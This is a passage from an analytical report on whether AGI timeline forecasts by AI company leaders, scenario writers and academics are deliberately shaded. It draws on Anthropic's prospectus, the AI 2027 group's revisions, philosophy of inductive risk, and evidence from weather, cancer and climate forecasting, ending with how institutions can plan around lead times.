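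Motives related to regulation are harder to infer. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a pause in AI development on condition that several leading companies in several countries stopped too. Fortune (2026) reported that people questioned the timing, because Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for its share sale the week before. Calling for a pause is an odd way to attract investors, though a cynic could say that it advertised how powerful Anthropic's products were. The same cynic could have attributed silence to greed. ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before while Amodei was asking for a slowdown. A company would do this if it were insincere, but also if it sincerely feared that stopping alone would give its rivals the lead.

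The best evidence that company leaders sincerely believe their timelines dates from before there was much money to raise. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, wrote at the end of 2011 that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged. He gave a lognormal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming no catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Its median is about 2027. DeepMind already had investors, so Legg had some incentive to shade his forecast, but he published a full distribution, and his dates are still close to those that company leaders name today.

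### What companies tell investors

A company preparing to sell shares to the public must publish a prospectus, so readers can compare what its leaders tell journalists with what they tell investors. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. In the filing, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research.

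According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. None of Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways is an arrival date. However, the plan depends on roughly the event that Amodei publicly forecasts, that AI will soon do AI research, so what Anthropic tells investors is consistent with what it tells journalists.

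Anthropic's video promoting its share sale gave investors an implied date for powerful AI. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* reports that Amodei spoke of AI largely solving four diseases in less than ten years. In an October 2024 essay, he had written that medical progress on this scale would take five to ten years after powerful AI arrived. If he still believes that, powerful AI would have to arrive by late 2031 for the diseases to be largely solved within ten years of November 2026. That is about a year after the latest date he gave the public in 2025.

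SpaceX warned investors that its plans for AI data centres in orbit and settlements on the moon and Mars relied on unproven technologies, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Reuters called this far more cautious than what Elon Musk had been saying in public. Elsewhere the filing was less cautious, attributing 93% of SpaceX's potential market to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026).

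A filing may be shaded too, because a company has different incentives when it writes a prospectus. Investors who lose money can sue over a misleading statement, and when Congress gave companies some protection in 1995 for forecasts that turn out wrong, it excluded initial public offerings. Because a warning carries very little of this risk, a company would do best to publish a high quantile, which for AGI may lie decades after the median. Most lawyers would rather leave the date out. The gap between Musk's interviews and SpaceX's filing therefore means that at least one of them differs from what he believes, or that they address different questions, but the gap alone doesn't show which.

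Money can also affect what leaders say about danger. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) set out the risks of powerful AI, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted his warning that trillions of dollars a year would tempt AI leaders to play them down. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did this in its own filing. An AI company would probably profit most from predicting that powerful AI will arrive soon and pose little danger. Amodei has paired his early dates with a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, so the profit motive does not explain his forecasts well.

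### Scenario writers

*AI 2027* aimed to make readers take the near future seriously, and the year in its title helped. Naming the scenario after the mode was honest, but the mode is also the earliest of the usual summary statistics, so it sounded the most urgent. Ord, writing for Forethought, expects the title to damage the forecasters' credibility. Many people took 2027 as a precise prediction, and if the year passes quietly they may dismiss both the forecasters and anyone else who warns about AI.

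Kokotajlo's own forecast was much wider than the title of *AI 2027* suggested. His early-2026 distribution peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030. By Ord's estimate, it gives a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% in later terms.

The group has revised its dates several times. Between April 2025, when *AI 2027* was published, and January 2026, Kokotajlo pushed back his median date for AI better than top experts by almost three years, to December 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved it about a year and a half earlier. The table tracks forecasts for the Automated Coder milestone.

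| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo gave two main reasons. He now thought the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also thought an Automated Coder would need 80% reliability on tasks that take a skilled person one year, down from his earlier figure of three years.

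A rough calculation shows how much each change matters. In April 2026 the record at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. Three working years is about 6,000 hours, which is 12 doublings away, or 66 months at the old pace and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes another 6 months. The group's own model gives earlier dates because it allows the trend to speed up. By this calculation, most of the shift came from the doubling time, which others can estimate from METR's published measurements. A forecaster who wanted an early date for its own sake would find it easier to shade the requirement, since nobody can measure it yet.

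The August forecast rests partly on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland and colleagues cite surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of 1.25 times and, seven months later, 4 times. Corrected for one unusually strong model, the surveys imply that the gain doubles about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo assumed a speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, which gave May 2028 in the simple version of the calculation. With the staff's estimates, the same calculation would have given about May 2027. It would have given spring 2030 if he had used the lowest speed-up he thought possible, 1.04, which was based on a METR experiment.

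He had a ready-made excuse for a date a year earlier and did not use it, which is better evidence against deliberate shading than his stated good intentions. These forecasts are not fully independent, however, because shading inside AI companies could reach outside forecasters in two ways. First, if Anthropic's staff exaggerate the gain by a constant factor, the doubling time is unaffected but the starting point is too high, and each doubling of exaggeration that a forecaster fails to remove makes the forecast date five months earlier. Second, in April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work.

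In November Lifland and colleagues went further and forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's simple extrapolations ran from July 2027 to mid-2028, and its full model, adjusted to match the latest evidence, gave a median of February 2027. The published date lies within the range of these estimates, but it depends heavily on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. That implies an AI-driven speed-up of between about 1.2 and 2.4 times, compared with the 1.7 the group used. At the low end, the group would have had much less reason to revise its forecast.

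The November post also calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and an early date makes both seem more urgent.

### What revision in both directions shows

In 2025 the group published a later date, which sounded less urgent and which newspapers could present as a retreat. Its revisions also followed evidence that outsiders could check. The group therefore probably does not just publish whatever date best serves its cause.

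Revising in both directions does not rule out a constant shift. A forecaster who privately believes 2030, then 2032, then 2030 again, but always publishes a date two years earlier, would publish 2028, 2030 and 2028. Those revisions are identical to an honest forecaster's, and the tests economists apply to revisions cannot detect the shift either. The group also knows that changing its mind earns trust. Its April post was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", which a calculating forecaster might also have written.

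The disagreement within the group is more informative about a constant shift. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead work for the same organisation, use the same model and gain much the same from an early date, yet their August medians for the Automated Coder span 26 months. Whatever effect their shared incentives have, their forecasts can still differ widely because their beliefs differ.

### Sceptics and academics

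Academics have historical reasons to be wary of publishing early dates. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Funding collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods known as AI winters, partly because results had fallen far short of such promises. A scientist who remembers them may keep an early date private, because colleagues can ridicule it as soon as the year passes, while a date decades away is discredited only if AGI arrives sooner.

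Rodney Brooks, a sceptic and roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018. He has scored it every January since and intends to continue until 2050, when he will be 95. He marked each prediction "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year or "not in my lifetime". He predicted that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would appear no earlier than 2048, and that one with a six-year-old's understanding of people would not appear in his lifetime. He also predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and gave himself credit in January 2024, when large language models had plainly become it.

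A "no earlier than" date works like a low quantile. It is wrong only if the event comes earlier, so a cautious forecaster can go many years without a miss. Brooks attaches no probabilities, so nobody can check whether the right share of events came before his dates. His scores are also better evidence about robots than about AGI as companies now define it. An AI that solves the Navier–Stokes problem can still lack the body and social sense of a dog, and his most pessimistic entries could still hold after the arrival of systems that do most office work.

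AI Forecast Ledger holds dated forecasts from two other academics. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, put human-level AI about a decade away, and the site lists his forecast as pending. He has since founded a company that develops an alternative to large language models, so he now has a commercial interest in doubt about them. Geoffrey Hinton expected progress too soon. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. The site marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. However, its graders tested whether radiologists had lost their jobs, not whether software had become better at reading scans.

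Sceptics have changed their forecasts despite ridicule and attachment to their stated positions. Hinton announced in 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant 10 to 20 years, roughly what many supporters of "long" timelines now say. The economist Ege Erdil, whose median forecast for the full automation of remote work was 2045, had moved his timeline earlier since 2023, while Kokotajlo had moved his later. Their timelines would more probably have moved apart if either had been defending a position for its own sake.

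### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known accusation of shading in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). Taylor described an AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably come within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

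Taylor then argued that early predictions attract money. The founder of the Human Brain Project, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years, and the project won a very large European grant before falling far short. Fear of a foreign rival also attracts money. In the 1980s Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government plan to build intelligent computers, alarmed other countries into spending more on AI, and then failed too. People who half-believe an early date can persuade themselves of it when their salaries depend on it, so the argument does not require everybody to lie.

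Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected in the comments to using "scam" for people who honestly report a biased belief. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but pointed out that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits and had not taken their dates from industry. Evidence that one group is biased towards an early date does not show whether the date is right. He added that people who expected AGI soon also felt silenced, because they feared being called alarmists, and that each side of an argument tends to see itself as the one under pressure.

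Alexander's second point has held up well. Twenty years from 2019 is 2039, which is about Ord's median and six years later than the Metaculus median, so the claim that Taylor's colleague called a lie is now close to a cautious forecast. Taylor's point about secrecy still holds, because readers still cannot check impressions of unreleased systems, and secrecy would be just as convenient for a company whose early date was wrong.

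### Selection without shading

Published dates can skew early even if no forecaster shades their estimate. In a hypothetical group of 300 researchers, 100 expect AGI in 2030, 100 in 2045 and 100 in 2070. Half of the first group publish their forecasts because the subject seems urgent to them, compared with a fifth of the second group and a tenth of the third. Readers therefore see 50 forecasts of 2030, 20 of 2045 and 10 of 2070. The median published date is 2030, although the median expectation among all 300 researchers is 2045.

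AI Impacts has tried to measure this effect by comparing public statements with surveys, which also reach people who would never have volunteered a date. It concluded that public statements lean early, but that the medians differ by less than a decade. It also found that people working on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. The gap was about five years among the most optimistic and sixty or more among the least optimistic. People who choose a field, or found a company in it, tend to believe that it will succeed, and the same self-selection helped to fill brokerage firms with people who were sincerely optimistic.

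For *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years away. A date in that range is near enough to interest readers, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone checks it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found no support for it.

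The cluster of forecasts around 20 years is weaker evidence of strategic shading than it looks. Somebody who honestly gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always have a median forecast 20 years away. The cluster may also partly reflect selection, because Armstrong and Sotala's collection contains only forecasts that were published and remembered.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, which suggested that expertise did not help. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed that this finding came from a spreadsheet error. Their collection of predictions did not record who was an expert, and they had misread a column about the method behind each prediction as if it did. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

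Selection also affects records of failed forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls the loudest predictions, and people repeat bold claims more often than dull ones. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, four were wrong. The correct one, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came from a bet in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more, but he never said that it would probably happen.

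### Inferring motive from a few statements

An early date is weaker evidence of shading if people who expect AGI soon are more likely to end up running AI companies. Suppose that half of all company leaders shade and that 90% of those who shade name a date within three years. If sincere leaders thought like ordinary researchers, perhaps 20% of them would also name such a date, and hearing one would raise the probability that a leader is shading from 50% to 82%. With the selection effect, perhaps 70% of sincere leaders would name such a date, and hearing one would raise the probability only to 56%.

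The missed deadlines add little evidence of strategic shading. If the four expired forecasts by company leaders had been honest medians, and independent of one another, there would have been a one in sixteen chance that all four were too early. If they had been honest 25% quantiles, the chance would have been nearly one in three. These figures overstate the evidence because the forecasts were not independent: Musk made two of the four, and all four deadlines fell in 2025. The record supports the claim that some company leaders name dates that are too early, but it doesn't show whether the cause is strategy, optimism or a habit of describing the most exciting plausible case.

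A company's spending is somewhat better evidence of its expectations than its public statements. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which would be reckless if the company privately expected AI progress to stall. But fast-growing sales of current products could also justify much of that spending, so the commitments show confidence in AI without indicating a specific timeline.

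Private documents would be even better evidence of shading. The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI has already made some of the founders' emails public. If a leader had told colleagues to expect AGI in 2032 and told an interviewer 2028 in the same month, using the same definition of AGI, neither selection nor honest error could explain the gap.

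## Whether forecasters should lean towards the safer error

If a government would suffer far more from preparing too late for AGI than from preparing too early, a forecaster might publish an earlier date than they privately expect, believing this helps the public. They would then lean towards the safer error, the one that would do less harm. Philosophers of science have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether experts should do this, usually over questions such as whether a drug is safe or a chemical causes cancer.

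### How much evidence is enough

Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Before setting off the first atomic bomb, the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be confident that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner wondered how confident they had needed to be, and why they thought that was enough.

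The same reasoning applies to a minister who wants a yes or no answer on whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance at 40%, and a wrong "no" would do three times as much harm as a wrong "yes". The expected harm is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for "no" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "yes", so the better answer is "yes", although the forecaster thinks AGI by 2035 is unlikely. On Rudner's view, the forecaster has to weigh the harms, since ignoring them amounts to treating them as equal.

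Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same reasoning. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a judgement about harm, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and report probabilities instead. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. If tests make it 99% likely that the batch is clean, it is worth using as long as an infection would be less than 99 times as bad as a successful vaccination is good. A vet who puts that ratio at 20 for a pet monkey should use the batch, but a doctor who puts it at 1,000 for a child should not. No single verdict on the batch suits both, and applying the strictest standard to everybody would be wrong for the monkeys.

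A published AI timeline has many more kinds of users than a batch of vaccine does, and an expert who shades a forecast towards the safer error has to decide on behalf of all of them how bad each error would be.

Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 99% accepts the hypothesis that it is 99%, and so must still judge how harmful it would be to be wrong. Jeffrey replied that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than any others, but conceded that Rudner's objection was a weighty difficulty for the view that they should only report probabilities, and might be fatal to it. Another difficulty was that physics textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching any probability to them. The textbook difficulty hardly matters for AI timelines, because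 careful forecasters already work with probabilities.

Rudner's reply seems too weak to justify much leaning, such as publishing 70% instead of 40%. A forecaster who hesitates between 38% and 42% could choose which to publish by weighing the harms of each error, but the minister's decision would rarely depend on that choice.

### Choices inside the forecast

Scientists also make judgement calls before they have a probability to report. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that scientists run "inductive risk" at every stage of a study. The term comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel and means the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

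Douglas's main example is dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats given different doses. Pathologists re-examined the liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to class some of the growths, so they voted. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their review.

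A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless will tend to understate the danger to the public, while one who classes them all as tumours will tend to burden industry with needless rules. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally prevent either bias, but higher doses visibly damaged the liver, so they could tell which slides came from heavily dosed rats. Regulators saw the totals but not the doubtful cases, so only the pathologists could weigh the two errors.

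The choice of model mattered even more. With 50 rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a 1% increase in cancer, so scientists could interpret the lack of a clear effect at the lowest dose as evidence of a safe threshold or as a result of the study's small size. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

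AI timelines contain similar choices. As the previous section described, Kokotajlo could have moved one calculated date a year earlier by using Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. The invented forecaster from earlier sections has a lognormal belief with a median wait of 6 years. If this forecaster faces three doubtful modelling choices, and resolving each towards an early date shortens every possible wait by a fifth, then resolving all three that way lowers the median to 6 × 0.8³ = 3.1 years. Even if the forecaster publishes the whole distribution, correctly labelled, a planner will have no way to tell that it leans towards early dates.

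Douglas does not defend leaning this far. The consequences of being wrong may affect how much evidence a scientist demands for each choice, but they are never evidence themselves, and "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is a bad argument. When the evidence leaves little doubt, those consequences hardly matter. A forecaster who resolved all three choices the same way regardless of the evidence would break these rules.

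Defenders of value-free science answer that experts can report the doubtful choices instead of making them. Scientists can run several models, or give the range of tumour counts. They can also weaken a claim until almost nobody could reasonably doubt it, as in "We cannot rule out AGI by 2030". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, gives its authors similar guidance. It distinguishes six states of knowledge, and says that authors should acknowledge when a process is poorly understood and give a full probability distribution only where the evidence supports one. A timeline forecaster could likewise publish the date that each doubtful assumption produces.

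Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that scientific enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, including one between saying more and being less likely to be wrong. "AGI may arrive at any time from next year to never" is almost certainly true, but it is too vague for a ministry to use in setting a budget. Someone has to decide how much extra risk of error to accept for a more precise forecast.

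Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers can't avoid value judgements, whatever form their reports take. One reason is that they often have to translate their beliefs into somebody else's terms. The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. A scientist who thinks the probability is somewhere between 85% and 93% has to pick one of the two terms, and the choice may depend on whether it would be worse to alarm people or to reassure them.

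Hedging therefore leaves forecasters some choices that can legitimately depend on which error would do more harm, but it makes those choices much smaller. The fair way for forecasters to handle them is to disclose which way they chose. A planner who reads "where the evidence was balanced, we chose the assumption that gave the earlier date" knows not to add a large margin for the same reason.

### Agreement with belief

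Weather forecasters have their own standard for this problem. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three ways in which a forecast can be good:

- consistency, or how well the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement
- quality, or how well it matches the weather
- value, or how much it helps the people who use it

A forecaster who leans towards the safer error gives up consistency, the match between the forecast and their own judgement, in the hope of giving users greater value. Outsiders can measure a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happened, from records. They can also estimate its value if they know what users do with it. But they usually cannot see whether it is consistent. Brooks and Doswell (1996), who studied ways of comparing forecasts with observations, said they could not assess consistency.

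A forecaster can be consistent without publishing a median. Under the lin-lin rule, the forecaster with a median of 6 years should name 3.1 years if being too late is three times as bad as being too early. "There is a one-in-four chance of AGI within 3.1 years" states the forecaster's belief exactly, but most readers will take "AGI in 3.1 years" as a best guess. The dispute about leaning is partly about how to label the number, which a forecaster can do in one sentence.

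An unlabelled lean also gives forecasters an excuse when they are wrong. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political forecasts over about two decades and compared them with what happened. The worst forecasters were "hedgehogs", who explain the world through one big idea, while "foxes", who draw on many, did better. One way hedgehogs defended their records, Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, was to say "I made the right mistake", meaning that it had been better to be safe than sorry.

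Tetlock tested the defence by adjusting the scores in the hedgehogs' favour. None of the adjustments closed the gap between them and the foxes. Experts also liked to say that a failed prediction had nearly come true, but Collins notes that almost nobody offered the same excuse for others' failed predictions.

Those experts gave their reasons after they knew the results. Unless experts state beforehand how much worse one error is than the other, the "safer" error can also change with the latest scandal. Critics blamed American intelligence agencies for failing to piece together the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001. After the agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, critics blamed them for inferring too much from the evidence. Analysts who overcorrected for the first failure would have been more likely to make the second.

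### Leaning twice

Leaning towards the safer error also fails when readers do the same. As shown earlier, a planner who mistakes the published 3.1 years for a median and applies the same three-to-one weight against being late will prepare for AGI arriving in 1.6 years, which is the forecaster's 9% quantile. A planner who started from the true median would choose that date only if being too late were about ten times as bad as being too early.

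Each such adjustment roughly halves the estimate. If the planner's department then passes on 1.6 years as its best estimate and another department adjusts it again, the estimate falls to 0.8 years. The forecaster gives a 2% chance of arrival by then, and planning for that date would suit a cost ratio of about 45 to one, which nobody in the chain believes is right.

The next table shows the results for three planners who take 3.1 years to be the median and account correctly for their own losses. The last two columns give the average loss, where one unit is the loss from a one-year error in the less harmful direction.

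| Planner's costs | Best date | Date after the misreading | Cost of the best date | Cost after the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too late is 3 times as bad | 3.1 years | 1.6 years | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Both errors are equally bad | 6.0 years | 3.1 years | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Too early is 3 times as bad | 11.8 years | 6.0 years | 14.9 | 17.4 |

The planner whom the forecaster meant to protect loses little, and still does better than by planning for the median without any adjustment, which would mean a loss of 9.6. The largest loss falls on a planner the forecaster did not have in mind, for whom acting too early is the worse mistake. This might be a school system that would have to retrain its teachers for changes that hadn't happened yet.

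These figures are based on losses that grow steadily with each year of error. If an emergency programme has to start all at once, or if it takes money from something urgent, preparing for 1.6 years could be much worse than the table suggests.

A planner who suspects that forecasters lean towards the safer error can try to adjust for it. But the planner, like the readers in earlier sections, does not know how much each forecaster shades, so the adjustment will also distort honest forecasts.

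### Rain, cancer and climate

Researchers have studied leaning, or signs of it, among weather forecasters, doctors and climate scientists.

In a 2008 paper, Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim compared The Weather Channel's rain forecasts with 14 months of weather at 42 places in the United States. Its forecasts for the next few days were about right between 40% and 90%, but the low ones overstated the chance of rain. Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the channel gave a 20% chance, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers notice a mistake more when unexpected rain ruins a picnic than when forecast rain doesn't come.

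This lean helps nobody who takes the published number literally, because it changes the decisions only of people who would have been better off with the true one. Suppose carrying an umbrella is one unit of trouble and getting soaked is ten, so that an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 10%. If the true chance is 5% and the forecaster publishes that, the viewer leaves the umbrella at home and loses 0.5 units on average. If the forecaster publishes 20% instead, the viewer carries it and loses one unit. A viewer for whom a soaking is 30 units of trouble would carry the umbrella either way, and one for whom it is four would leave it at home either way.

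A 2001 study by the physicians Elizabeth Lamont and Nicholas Christakis made a rare direct comparison of forecasters' private beliefs with what they would say. It covered 326 cancer patients whose doctors were referring them to hospices in Chicago. For each patient, the doctor gave a best estimate of survival and the estimate they would give if the patient insisted on one. The doctors would have shared their best estimate with only 37% of the patients. They would have given no estimate to 23% and a different estimate to 40%, and about seven in ten of these different estimates were more optimistic than the doctor's best estimate.

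| | Median survival |
|---|---|
| What doctors would tell patients | 90 days |
| What doctors believed | 75 days |
| What happened | 26 days |

Of the 64-day gap between the doctors' statements and the outcomes, 15 days came from a deliberate shift and 49 from honest error. If we had only the statements and outcomes, we might have attributed the whole gap to kindness. The doctors' answers about what they would say were hypothetical, and some might have been more or less frank at the bedside.

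It is also unclear whether optimism was the safer error. In 1998 Jane Weeks and colleagues reported that patients with advanced cancer who expected to live at least six months were more likely to choose life-extending treatment over comfort care. Those who chose it were treated more aggressively but were no more likely to survive six months, once the study adjusted for how ill they were. A doctor who adds two weeks to a prognosis to spare a patient's feelings may also influence which treatment the patient chooses.

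For climate scientists, the evidence of a lean is indirect. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend towards "least drama", because they value restraint and critics accuse them of alarmism. One of the paper's examples is sea level, which satellites measured rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while the best estimate in the IPCC's 2001 report was less than 2. The IPCC's 2007 projections of a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century left out any future rapid acceleration in ice flow, because scientists did not know how to estimate it.

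Leaving out what one can't estimate is one of the choices Douglas describes as made inside the forecast. The omission protected the authors from being accused of speculation, but it made the range look safer to anyone who planned a sea wall by its upper end.

Other climate forecasts were too high. The IPCC's 2013 report found that 111 of 114 model runs showed faster surface warming between 1998 and 2012 than was measured. A selection of forecasts that were too low can't establish a general lean, for the same reason that a selection of early AI predictions can't. Brysse and colleagues' argument about scientific culture is plausible, but ignorance about ice sheets alone would have produced the same sea-level error.

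The direction of these leans should worry anyone who hopes AI forecasters would lean for the public's benefit. Broadcasters avoided angry viewers, and doctors avoided a painful conversation. If Brysse and colleagues are right, climate scientists avoided ridicule at some risk to the public. Forecasters can easily feel that the error safer for them is also safer for everyone else.

### Crying wolf

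Some people who worry about AI think the public is too hard on warnings that come to nothing. If a wolf attack is 100 times as bad as turning out for an alarm, an alarm is worth raising whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. That allows up to 99 false alarms for each real one, because 100 alarms together are no worse than the attack they prevent. Under this rule, most warnings will come to nothing even if everyone is honest and well informed.

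The arithmetic assumes that people respond to every alarm. One objection is that the neighbours have less to lose than the shepherd. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as a disturbed night for the shepherd, but only ten times as bad for the neighbours, they will want at least a 10% chance of a wolf before they get out of bed.

Imagine that in one year the shepherd sees strong signs of a wolf on 10 nights, when the chance is 50%, and weak signs on 200 nights, when it is 2%. On average, five wolves will come on the nights with strong signs and four on the nights with weak signs. If the shepherd gives the same cry on all 210 nights, the chance that a wolf comes on any of them is 9/210, or about 4%. The neighbours stop coming, and all nine wolves reach the sheep. If the shepherd cries only on the 10 nights with strong signs, the neighbours come and stop five wolves. If the shepherd could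 shout the probability, the neighbours would still come on those 10 nights, and the shepherd could still watch the flock alone on the other 200.

The neighbours should also be careful about how much trust they withdraw. Suppose a forecaster warns of a 10% danger in each of ten years and nothing happens. Ten quiet years had a 35% chance if the warnings were accurate, and a 90% chance if the true danger was only 1% a year. A listener who began by thinking these two cases equally likely should now see a 72% chance that the forecaster exaggerates tenfold, which is a reason to trust the forecaster less but is far from proof. If the forecaster had said each year that the disaster would happen, one quiet year would have shown the claim was wrong.

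Some alarms look false because people acted on them. Programmers spent years before 2000 repairing software that stored the year as two digits, and when little broke on 1 January, many people decided the danger had been imaginary. The same could happen with a warning about AGI. Several forecasts in this report assume no deliberate slowdown. If an early date persuaded governments to slow AI down, the date would pass without AGI and the forecaster would seem to have been wrong, even though the forecast's assumption had not held.

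Tornado warnings show that false alarms can lead to deaths. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States, where about three warnings in four were false alarms. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. The areas may have differed in ways the study did not account for, but the result held for several ways of drawing the areas and choosing the period.

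In Simmons and Sutter's study of tornado warnings, more warning time reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms raised them. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by warning more readily, which would cause more false alarms, or by warning less readily. Neither error was clearly the safer one to lean towards, even though a single missed tornado is worse than a single false alarm.

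Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) tested the effect in an experiment. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if they did nothing and the roads froze. They saw a temperature forecast and a recommendation, and the share of recommendations that were false alarms differed between groups. Very high and very low shares led to worse decisions, but lowering the share slightly made no significant difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, people were more likely to follow the advice and made better decisions.

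Salting roads is a small decision that people can repeat and learn from, while an AI timeline concerns one event, and its readers may never have compared a probability with what happened. Even so, the road-salting experiment is evidence against the common assumption that the public needs a simple warning and can't use a probability.

In 2023 some people working on AI risk feared that, if AGI was more than ten years away, politicians who had taken the danger seriously would look foolish by 2028 and would be harder to convince when it mattered. Others replied that AI would keep visibly improving, so few people would think the warnings had been baseless. The second view has held up better so far, since progress has been faster than most forecasters expected. But critics often treat a call for regulation, or an estimate that disaster has a small chance of happening, as a failed prediction that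 it would happen.

An unlabelled early date makes that mistake easier. If the invented forecaster announces "AGI in 2030" and the year ends without it, listeners have reason to trust the next date less. If the forecaster had instead announced a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2030, its not arriving by then would have been the expected result, and the people who most needed to be ready would have had the same date to plan around.

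## How institutions can plan when the arrival date is uncertain

An institution told that there is "a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2030" still has to decide how to prepare. Ministries and laboratories need to know whether a particular preparation, such as training inspectors or passing a law, would be ready in time, and how much they would lose by starting it later. Both answers depend on the lead time, which is the time from the decision to start until the preparation works. Institutions seldom need to know the most likely year of arrival.

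### Lead time

The invented forecaster from earlier sections has a lognormal belief about when AGI will arrive, with a median wait of 6 years. Suppose a government is considering a preparation that takes three years and protects people only if it is complete when AGI arrives. If work starts now, the forecaster puts the chance that AGI arrives before the preparation is complete at 24%. Starting a year later raises that chance to 34%. The delay matters only if AGI arrives between three and four years from now, which has about a 10% chance.

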